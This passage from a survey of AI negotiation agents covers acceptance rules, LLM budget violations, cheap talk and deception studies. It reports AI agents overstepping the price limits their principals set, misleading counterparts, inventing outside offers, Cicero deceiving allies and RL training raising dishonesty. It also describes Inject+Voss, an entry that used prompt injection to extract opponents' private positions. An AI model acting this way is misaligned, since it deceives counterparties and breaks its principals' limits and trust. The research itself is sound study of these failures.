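|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Giving the seller a list helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, and the gain with DeepSeek-R1 was 0.070. The seller's loss is less certain, and with DeepSeek-R1 it was only 0.016. With both models, buyers got no clear benefit from having their own list. The extra impasses when only the seller had a list may be due to chance, because two runs of the same setting without lists had impasse rates of 13% and 5%.

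Agents that were given a list of the other side's preferences read and remembered it. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its private reasoning. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important preferences and got the direction right. For buyers with a list, accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, and it rose more slowly for sellers. One buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, and cared little about the trade-in allowance or the down payment. These results don't show that agents can infer preferences that well, because the list supplied them. Agents without a list had to infer preferences from the conversation, and they were less accurate but still better than chance.

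### Concessions without compensation

To find out where the knowledge went, the researchers measured two things each time an agent revised its offer. The concession c adds up the changes in the direction that the agent believed the other side preferred. The own gain g averages the changes on the agent's K most important terms, counting a change as positive if it favoured the agent:

c = Σ max(0, d·Δ)

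g = (1/K) · Σ sign(θ)·Δ

Here Δ is the change in a term, d is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent believes the other side prefers, and θ is the agent's own weight on the term. Suppose the buyer in the repair contract moves from slow at 80 to fast at 100. The price range is 70, so the extra 20 is a concession of 20/70, or about 0.29. Delivery improves by a full step, so the buyer's own gain is (1 − 0.29)/2, or about 0.36. If the buyer instead offers 100 for the slow repair, the concession is the same but its own gain is about −0.14.

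An agent that used its knowledge well would usually have a positive own gain when it conceded. In the car negotiations, own gain was typically close to zero or negative. When only one side had a list, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions than the other did. DeepSeek-R1 agents moved their offers towards what they thought the other side wanted, whether they were buying or selling. Qwen3-235B agents did the same as sellers, but as buyers they moved their offers away from what they thought the seller wanted.

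The own gain is a crude measure because it ignores the size of the weights. An agent that gives up its fourth priority to win its first can score zero even though the trade is good. But the final contracts also suggest that sellers gave things away. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior got nearly the same price as those that didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000. These terms made up more than half of buyers' utility, compared with 17% for price.

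The instructions probably contributed to this. Both agents were told that making a deal was important and, after turn 15, to converge on terms both could accept. That could make an agent more willing to concede, but it doesn't explain why sellers conceded more than buyers.

In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price followed the first price either side proposed and depended little on how much each side cared about price. A seller that cares mostly about money should get a higher price by giving way on other terms, but these sellers didn't reliably make that trade.

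### Spelling out each trade

As a remedy, the researchers then required both agents to name a term to concede and a term to demand in return before every offer, and to combine them into a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". This should have helped if the agents had just been forgetting to ask for something in return.

| Setting (Qwen3-235B) | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Distance from an efficient deal | Impasses |
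|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists, no plan | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
| No lists, with plan | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both lists, no plan | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both lists, with plan | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

The lists brought the deals closer to efficient ones, but the plans did not. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. In one exchange, for example, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller offered to include accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each package made sense by itself, but the seller's took away the higher allowance the buyer wanted in return for the down payment. The template made each agent plan one swap at a time, whereas Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent compares complete deals before it makes an offer.

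### People, language models and Bayesian agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players took turns proposing to swap some chips of one colour for some of another, for nine turns in total. The other two each accepted or declined, and if both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade.

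The researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 216 people, who played 144 games with two, three or four colours and kept the money they gained. They then replayed the games from the same starting positions with Bayesian agents and two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each Bayesian agent kept a set of possible values for the other players and discarded those that didn't fit their responses. It proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, allowing for the chance that nobody would accept.

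| Share of the maximum total gain | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents earned the most, although with two colours their lead over people was not statistically significant. GPT-4o did not differ significantly from people in any version. As the number of colours grew, people and GPT-4o captured less of the possible gain, while the Bayesian agents' share stayed about the same.

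Qian and colleagues report that players often refused the Bayesian agents' offers and seldom refused the language models', though they give no refusal rates. The accepted offers help explain why. With three colours, a Bayesian agent gained $3.17 on average when another player accepted its proposal, compared with $1.21 for a person, $0.44 for GPT-4o and $0.33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, which the researchers interpret as a concern for fairness. In its accepted offers, GPT-4o gave an average of 1.8 chips for every chip it received. With two colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 on its accepted offers, despite instructions never to propose a trade at a loss.

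GPT-4o could match people's total while gaining so little from its own proposals because the total also includes the gains of the player who accepts. In a group of identical agents, an agent that makes generous offers also receives them. A principal whose agent trades with tougher ones would not get back the money its agent gave away. The experiment didn't test this, since every group contained only one type of player.

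The Bayesian agents also had unusually easy opponents to model. Their designers programmed them to assume that other players accept any trade that leaves them better off, and the other players in these games were Bayesian agents that did so. People sometimes refuse a profitable trade because it seems unfair, and a Bayesian agent would wrongly infer from the refusal that they value the chips less than they do.

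## Accepting, refusing and walking away

Suppose the seller offers the slow repair at 85 with three rounds left. The buyer would gain 15 by accepting. If it refuses, the seller might come down to 75, or the deadline might pass and leave the buyer with nothing. An agent's acceptance condition is its rule for deciding whether to accept the current offer or wait for a better one that might not come.

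### How long to hold out

Deciding when to take an offer that may not come back is an optimal stopping problem. Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, solve it by working backwards from the deadline. Let vⱼ be the gain the agent can expect if it refuses the current offer while j more are still to come. After the last offer there is nothing to wait for, so v₀ = 0. Before that,

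vⱼ = E[max(X, vⱼ₋₁)] − C

where X is the gain from the next offer and C is the cost of waiting for it. The agent should accept any offer that gains it at least vⱼ.

Suppose each price the seller names for the slow repair is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, and waiting costs nothing. The next offer would gain the buyer 20 on average, so with one offer to come, the buyer should accept any price up to 80. This limit falls to 75 with two offers to come, about 72 with three, and 66 in the first of ten rounds. If each further offer costs 2, the buyer should accept higher prices, up to 82 with one offer to come and about 78 with two. As the number of remaining rounds grows, the limit falls towards 72.65. A price of 72.65 gains the buyer 27.35, which is the index that Weitzman's rule gives to an offer that costs 2 to see.

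Offers that cover several issues can look random to the other side, even though real sellers don't name random prices. A seller can often choose among many deals that it values equally, and it doesn't know which of them the buyer likes best. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition of 2011, only 25% of moves were better for the other side than the move before.

The stopping rule scored higher than every agent from the 2010 and 2011 competitions when Baarslag and Hindriks tested it against an opponent that made random offers. This was a favourable test, because the rule's assumption about the opponent was exactly right. Against opponents that concede over time, the agent first has to predict their offers. When Baarslag and Hindriks paired the rule with a prediction method, it still improved on common alternatives.

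### Rules that need no forecast

Most classical agents use simpler rules. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) collects and compares them. Suppose the buyer raises its offer for the slow repair by 2 each round, and the seller's price rises in some rounds and falls in others. In round ten the buyer can only accept or refuse.

| Round | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
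|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own next offer | 74 | 76 | 78 | 80 |
| Seller's price | 86 | 84 | 90 | 85 |

The most common rule is to accept an offer if it is worth at least as much to the agent as the offer it is about to make. Here the seller's price is always above the buyer's next offer, so the buyer refuses every time and the negotiation ends without a deal. If the buyer's offers had risen by 3 a round, its next offer in round eight would have been 84, and it would have accepted the seller's price. The rule therefore depends on the bidding strategy to concede enough before the deadline.

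A time-based rule accepts any offer from a set time onward. If the rule took effect in round nine, the buyer would pay 90 and gain 10.

The combined rule accepts whenever the next-offer rule would. After a set time, it also accepts any offer at least as good as the best in a recent window. The window is as long as the time remaining. In round nine, one round remains, so the buyer looks back one round, sees the earlier price of 84 and refuses 90. In round ten, no time remains, so it accepts 85 and gains 15. If the seller's price fell every round, each offer would be the best so far, and the combined rule would accept in round nine, as the time-based rule does.

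To compare the rules, Baarslag and colleagues took the bidding strategies of three leading agents from the 2010 competition and gave them 102 different acceptance conditions. Each combination negotiated against all seven agents from that year in four scenarios. The opponents could not accept, so every agreement came from the rule under test. These are some of the results, with an impasse counting as zero:

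| Rule | Agreements | Average utility per agreement | Average utility overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any utility of at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| Accept any utility of at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| Accept anything after 95% of the time | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Accept if as good as own next offer | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| The same, but allow a small gap | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 |
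| Combined rule after 98% of the time | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

An agent that accepts only excellent offers gets excellent deals but too few of them. The combined rule had the best overall score, about 12% above the plain next-offer rule. It also beat the acceptance rules written by the agents' designers, which scored 0.737. None of the scenarios had a discount factor, and with one, waiting until 98% of the time has passed could lose more value than it gains.

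### When the right result is no deal

Now suppose the slow repair costs the seller 110, while the buyer still values it at 100. The seller comes down steadily from 140 and asks 115 in round nine. At least one side loses money at any price, so both agents should leave without a deal.

The next-offer rule handles this correctly as long as the buyer never plans to offer more than 100. The time-based rule accepts 115 and loses 15. So does the combined rule, because 115 is the best price in the window. This problem couldn't arise in Baarslag and colleagues' experiment, because in its scenarios no agreement was worse than an impasse. Allowing a small gap can also cause a loss. A buyer that is about to offer 98 and tolerates a gap of 5 would accept 102.

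A designer can prevent all these losses by requiring any deal to be worth at least as much to the agent as no deal. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, a rule-based agent on its last turn accepts any offer within its hard limit. The tournament's software also prohibits every agent, including the language models, from accepting an offer outside its own limit.

An agent should leave a negotiation once the chance of a good deal is too small to justify another round. If the buyer sees a 10% chance of gaining 10 from the next offer, and another round costs 2, it should leave because the expected gain is only 1. If another shop has already offered a slow repair at 90, leaving is worth 10 to the buyer, so it should pay this seller at most 90.

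*A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025) describes some agents that use two thresholds when negotiating cloud-computing contracts. They accept offers above the upper threshold, reject offers below the lower one and make a counter-offer in between.

Agents can also find out sooner that no deal is possible if the protocol lets them say what they would never accept. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) proposes attaching these constraints to counter-offers. If the buyer rules out any price above 100, a seller with a cost of 110 can leave at once. However, a seller with a cost of 60 would learn that it can ask for almost 100. It is safer to rule out terms that reveal less, such as a delivery date the buyer could not use.

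### A limit in code and a limit in a prompt

A classical agent checks its limit in code, so it can break the limit only if the code or the number is wrong. Agent Smith came last of the seven agents in the 2010 competition because of an error in its acceptance condition, but a programmer can find such an error, fix it and know that it won't return.

An LLM agent reads its limit in the prompt, along with the product description, the other instructions and everything the other side has written, and then produces a reply. Nothing forces it to compare the price with the limit, so it can misjudge an offer even after judging a hundred correctly.

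*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Nine language models bought and sold 50 products, including cars, electronics and real estate, and each model played both roles against every model. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets: 120% of retail, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, or 80% of wholesale. The prompts told buyers not to exceed the budget "under any circumstances" and sellers not to go below wholesale, so no acceptable deal existed at the lowest budget.

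| Model | Bought over budget (%) | Sold below cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

No model exceeded its budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. Across the other three budget levels, the average rate of overspending was therefore two-thirds higher than the rate in the table, at nearly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.6% for GPT-4.1. Most sellers went below cost more often at the lowest budget than at any other. Qwen2.5-7B sellers did so in almost 18.5% of negotiations at that level, and o4-mini sellers went below cost only at that level.

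GPT-4o-mini broke the fewest budgets as a buyer but was among the four worst models at staying above cost as a seller, so a low rate in one role doesn't always mean that a model checks its limit carefully. The models also faced the trade-off between good terms and frequent agreement as sellers. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per deal but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two best and made 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5.

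Some of the violations may be GPT-4o's misreadings. The agents conversed freely, and GPT-4o decided whether the buyer had accepted and extracted the price from the seller's message. If a seller asked for 105 and the buyer replied that it would take the item for 95, GPT-4o would record a price of 105 if it counted the reply as acceptance. Bergemann and colleagues used tool calls and told models to calculate their gain before accepting, and they found much lower violation rates for o3 and GPT-4.1 as buyers.

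### Overpaying and bargaining without end

Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyers paid more than the retail price when their budget was 120% of it. Often, the seller asked for the budget, the buyer revealed it, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure and the buyer accepted. The paper reports that buyers were instructed to keep their budget to themselves unless necessary, but the full prompt in its appendix includes only an instruction not to reveal their thoughts or strategy. Buyers running on GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way.

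Buyers with generous budgets also seemed to settle too early. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this gap exists because low budgets force larger discounts. A buyer with a budget of 80% of the retail price, for example, needs a discount of at least 20% to make a valid deal. The gap is still a reason not to set an agent's limit at the full balance of a bank account when the item is worth much less.

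Other negotiations reached neither an agreement nor a rejection, and Zhu and colleagues called these deadlocked if they lasted 30 rounds. Weaker models acting as buyers with low budgets caused most of the deadlocks, especially Qwen2.5-7B. They kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, when they should have left. Such a buyer loses less than one that overspends, but a firm could wait a long time for a result that was clear by the fifth round.

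A slow model can also miss good deals. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ended up with a trading partner only 2.5% of the time, because its replies on the researchers' workstation took longer than the 90-second limit.

### Taking the first proposal

A buyer that can approach several sellers can make another kind of mistake. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents deal with the agents of restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Its agent searches a catalogue, messages businesses and receives proposals listing items and prices. It makes a purchase by paying for one of the proposals. If the order meets every requirement, the customer gains its value minus its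 price, and otherwise loses the price.

The agents chose the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. In some settings, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, although it was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, wherever they appeared in the list.

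An agent loses nothing by paying the first business to respond if all the proposals are equally good. But suppose three shops would quote 75, 85 and 95 for the slow repair, and their replies arrive in random order. An agent that takes the first quote pays 85 on average, while one that waits for all three pays 75. The stopping formula doesn't justify taking the first quote, because it assumes that a refused offer disappears. Shops' quotes usually stay open for a while, so the agent can collect them all before it decides.

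More choice also led to worse results. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted one of their early proposals. They didn't test this explanation separately, and most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given only the three best matches.

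### More willing to agree than people

*AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which language models acted as suppliers and retailers and negotiated prices and quantities. The models bargained much as people do but were more willing to close a deal. The study itself, *Talking terms*, compared the models with people from an earlier experiment and varied whether the supplier's cost was public, private, ambiguous or misrepresented. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* summarises the effect as higher efficiency but possibly more unequal deals.

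Being more willing to agree helps when people would turn down a good deal out of pride or stubbornness. Qian and colleagues found a similar difference in their game with coloured chips, where people often refused each other's trades and language models seldom did. This willingness is a fault when the deal is worse than no deal, but researchers can't tell the fault from the advantage in studies where a profitable deal always exists.

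Telling a model the lowest profit it should accept can help. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people acted as retailers and language models as suppliers. The models reproduced many patterns of human bargaining, but they behaved stably only after the researchers specified this minimum, called a reservation profit. In the repair contract, this would mean telling the seller's agent that the job costs 60 and that it should refuse any deal that earns less than, say, 5. The model can then check each offer against that minimum instead of having to decide for itself how small a profit is too small.

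### Is agreeableness the cause?

Bergemann and colleagues blame such failures on training that rewards models for being fluent and agreeable. A model trained to please whoever is writing to it might treat the seller as another user to satisfy. This is consistent with the models' willingness to agree and with the buyers that revealed their budgets when asked.

A wish to please doesn't explain other failures well. An agreeable buyer wouldn't haggle for 30 rounds with a seller that has already named its lowest price. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* mostly kept to fixed prices whether their position was strong or weak, which looks more like rigidity than agreeableness. When three businesses send proposals, accepting the first doesn't please the other two.

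In 2024, Davidson and others reported that models frequently accepted offers worse than an available alternative and lost track of their goals between rounds. Newer models make these errors much less often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations and the strongest tier in none. Developers train strong models to be helpful too, so the worst errors probably come from poor arithmetic and inattention to instructions rather than from that training.

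Some failures persist in stronger models, so a principal who switches to a better model may still see them. GPT-4.1 sellers broke their limits under pressure from o3, and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept a price it had just argued against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the first proposal as strongly as the older GPT-4o did.

Rewards for finishing a task may explain more of a model's tendency to close deals than agreeableness does. Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to imitate recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled their surplus share but reduced their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then brought the deal rate back up but lost some of the surplus. They attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a loss-making deal. A model can learn to close deals from such a reward without any training in politeness.

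Prompts can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues told both agents that they were "aiming to complete the transaction" at the best possible price, so a buyer whose budget was too low for a deal was instructed both to buy and to refuse. Nobody has yet separated these causes by comparing the same model before and after helpfulness training. A principal can remove such phrases from the prompt and state that leaving without a deal is acceptable.

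## Arguing, disclosing and deceiving in words

When the other side refuses an offer, a classical agent can change the offer, repeat it or leave. An agent that can argue can also try to change what the other side believes or wants.

### Reasons, threats and rewards

In argumentation-based negotiation, agents give reasons as well as offers. A 1998 paper by Simon Parsons, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings illustrates this with two agents doing odd jobs. One needs a nail to hang a picture, but the other needs its nail to hang a mirror and won't give it up. The first agent argues that the second could hang the mirror with a screw and a screwdriver, and offers to supply them. The second agent didn't know it had an alternative to the nail, so the two could not have found this deal by exchanging offers for the nail alone.

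The same can happen in the repair contract. Suppose the buyer's agent asks why a fast repair costs more, and the seller's agent explains that a technician has to work on Saturday. The buyer's agent replies that the machine is free from Thursday, so the technician can start early. This cuts the seller's cost for a fast repair from 70 to 60 and raises the surplus from 60 to 70. At a price of 95, each side gains 35. The seller's agent might still press for a higher price by threatening to give the slot to another customer, and the buyer's agent might promise its next repair order in return for the lower price.

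Jennings and colleagues sort such arguments into threats, rewards and appeals, which give the other side a reason to prefer one option. An agent can also criticise an offer without making a new one. If the buyer's agent replies that the price is fine but the delivery is too late, the seller's agent can rule out all the slow deals at once. In a 2003 survey, Iyad Rahwan and others stressed that most other methods treat preferences as fixed, although people often form them from incomplete or mistaken information and revise them when they learn more.

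A program can use a reason only if it can work out what follows from it, so designers wrote the agents' beliefs, goals and arguments in formal logic. The remark about Thursday would have been a formula, with rules connecting it to start dates, overtime and costs. Ordinary logic fails when agents contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If an agent recorded both that the repair takes a week and that it doesn't, it could prove anything, including that it should pay 200. Parsons and his co-authors instead used a logic in which conflicting arguments can defeat one another.

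Negotiation by argument took a lot of work to set up, and it seldom left the laboratory. Both agents needed the same vocabulary, and someone had to write the rules for each kind of deal. It was unclear when an agent should stop exchanging offers and start arguing. One proof showed that arguing can speed up agreement, but it assumed that agents could measure which arguments brought a deal closer. Badly designed agents could repeat the same arguments forever.

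### When to believe a costless statement

Much of what negotiators write costs nothing and commits them to nothing. Economists call this cheap talk. Suppose the seller's agent thinks the buyer's limit for a slow repair is equally likely to be 80 or 100, and the buyer writes that it cannot pay more than 80. A buyer with either limit would write this to get a lower price, so

P(limit is 80 | claim) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

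The claim leaves the probability where it was, and the seller should ignore it.

Now suppose the seller can add either fast delivery or a warranty for 20, but not both, and asks which one the buyer wants. A buyer that values fast delivery at 30 and the warranty at 5 gains 10 by asking for fast delivery and nothing by asking for the warranty. It has no reason to lie, so the seller can believe the answer.

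When interests partly conflict, a vague statement can be credible where an exact one isn't, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Suppose the shop has inspected the machine and knows how many hours of work would be best for the buyer, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The buyer decides how many hours to order, and the shop always wants 10 more than is best for the buyer. If the buyer believed exact figures, the shop would inflate them. But the buyer can believe the shop if it says only that the job is small, meaning under 30 hours, or large. The buyer then orders the midpoint of the range, which is 15 hours for a small job and 65 for a large one.

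The shop has no reason to lie about this. If the job needs exactly 30 hours, the shop would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The number it would like is closer to 15 for a smaller job and closer to 65 for a larger one. If the shop wanted 25 or more extra hours, the buyer could not trust even this simple description.

When two sides haggle only over price, one gains what the other loses, which leaves little room for credible talk. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons described an exception in 1989, in which a buyer that admits it is keen may pay more but also makes the seller more likely to keep negotiating. This is worthwhile only for a buyer with a lot to gain from a deal, so the admission is informative.

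### From learned bluffs to language models

In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained neural networks on 5,808 conversations in which people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items. The networks first learned to imitate the conversations, then practised negotiating to score more points. Although nobody had programmed the tactic, some learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. A buyer who doesn't need a warranty could similarly demand one, then drop the demand in exchange for a lower price.

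Meta's Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then move simultaneously, and are not bound by their promises. A language model wrote Cicero's messages, while a separate planning program chose the moves and supplied the intentions that the messages should express. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Meta had designed it to be largely honest, but Peter Park and others later pointed to games in which it deceived its allies.

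Some of the benefit of talking comes from coordination, which doesn't require persuasion. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that could communicate only by agreeing on structured deals. They won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that used the same method to choose moves but could not communicate.

With large language models, researchers could change an agent's manner by describing it in the prompt. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia et al., 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for such experiments. In one game, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's value was 60, and neither knew the other's figure. Agents that pretended to be desperate improved their payoffs by 20% against a standard GPT-4. One buyer wrote that its funds were very limited and that a price of 45 would mean the world to it. In its private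 reasoning, it had planned to "show desperation to try and get a better deal".

Any buyer can claim to be desperate, so a rational seller would ignore the claim. However, the instruction to act desperate may also have changed the prices the agent proposed. Isolating the effect of the pleading would have required keeping the offers the same and varying only the words.

### The MIT competition

The competition mentioned earlier, with 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations, provides much more evidence about tone. MIT researchers ran it online in February 2025 as a round-robin tournament between agents the entrants had prompted. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, based on 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports the same main findings for the full competition.

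Entrants could practise on the sale of a used lamp and later on a rental contract. Their final prompts had to work in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, another rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, while in the other two the agents could create value by trading concessions across issues. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and was told it could walk away. The judges considered how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how few turns it took, and the impression it left, which its counterpart rated in a questionnaire designed for human negotiators.

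To measure warmth and dominance, the researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised them. One of the researchers also rated some of the prompts as a check. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing a non-judgmental understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive, competitive and focused on one's own interests. An agent could be high or low on both. For continuous outcomes such as value claimed, the researchers fitted the equation

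outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

They used a similar equation for the probability of a deal.

| Outcome | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | More deals | No significant difference |
| Value created, several issues | More overall, no significant difference per deal | Less per deal |
| Value claimed | More overall with several issues, less per deal | More per deal |
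| Counterpart's impression | Better | No significant difference |

Warm agents could get less from each deal and still come out ahead because they had fewer impasses. For example, a warm agent that reached a deal 80% of the time and earned 45 points from each would average 36 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that earned 55 points per deal but agreed only 60% of the time would average 33. This advantage would disappear if the other side had very poor alternatives, because it might then keep negotiating even with a cold agent, as Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, points out in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

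Two entries show how much combining the traits matters. One, called The Art of the Deal, was told to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value, claiming value and leaving a good impression.

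In the transcripts, warm agents expressed gratitude more often and presented more of their proposals as possibilities. Dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions. Models may not do much of this unless prompted. In *LLM Rationalis?*, active listening and empathetic questions made up 30% of people's strategies but less than 5% of the models'.

The results don't prove that adding friendly sentences to a prompt improves it. Warm prompts may also have been better in other ways, and the equation includes only warmth and dominance. The same researchers also ran 1,550 negotiations between the agents and 259 people. People's ratings of their experience correlated with the agents' ratings at 0.54, so warmth probably leaves a better impression on people too.

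Before each negotiation, the overall winner, NegoMate, wrote an analysis of its role, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point, the other side's likely priorities and several possible strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left. Negotiation textbooks recommend the same preparation, but no person would do it in full before each of nearly 400 negotiations.

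Another tactic, which had no human equivalent, was to write text that the opposing language model would treat as an instruction. An agent called Inject+Voss used it to get opponents to reveal their private positions. It claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. Its creator reported working for a company that sells negotiation software to large corporations. NegoMate's prompt included safeguards to keep opponents from obtaining its preparation.

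### Misleading the other side

Inject+Voss needed a prompt written for the purpose. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether models mislead without such instructions. Five models bargained over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both sides simultaneously sent a price and a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two. Some agents knew both sides' price limits, while others knew only their own limit and the range of possible limits for the other side. There was always a price at which both sides could profit.

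GPT-5.2 then read each conversation and rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. For credulity, 2 meant evaluating the other side's claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. These are the results when only one side knew both limits, with an impasse counting as zero surplus:

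| Model | Informed side's honesty, as seller / buyer | Uninformed side's credulity, as buyer / seller | Informed side's surplus share (%), as seller / buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 | 29 / 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 | 28 / 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 | 33 / 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 | 41 / 33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 | 42 / 35 |

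The informed agents seldom told outright lies, but they regularly misled the other side. One seller with a limit of $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. Asking for more than one's limit is normal bargaining, but calling the price fair made the message misleading. The scores depend on GPT-5.2's judgement of what counts as misleading rather than normal bargaining.

The surplus shares are more surprising. In theory, the informed side should gain from its knowledge, but here it got less than half of the surplus with every model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that uninformed agents opened with extreme prices and informed agents conceded towards them. However, one sentence in their methods section defines the two conditions the opposite way from the rest of the paper. If that sentence were correct, the informed side would have come out ahead, as it did when Erdogan and colleagues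 gave exact figures to one side of an auction. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to earn more from their deals. The trained models got better deals but became more dishonest. When both sides trained together, they became aggressive rather than cooperative, in a way that favoured sellers, and their total gains fell below those of the untrained models. A firm that trains its agent only on profit may therefore unintentionally teach it to mislead.

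Some models also claim to have other offers when they have none. *LLM Rationalis?* found this most often with o4-mini. A real outside offer is one of the best reasons for the other side to concede, so a model can gain a lot by inventing one if the other side believes it.

A false claim can also make both sides lose a deal. In the failed negotiation described earlier, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller lied about its cost. Erdogan and colleagues found that the GPT-5.1 buyer repeated the lie as fact in its private explanation, although a careful buyer would have treated it as cheap talk.

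### Leaking private limits

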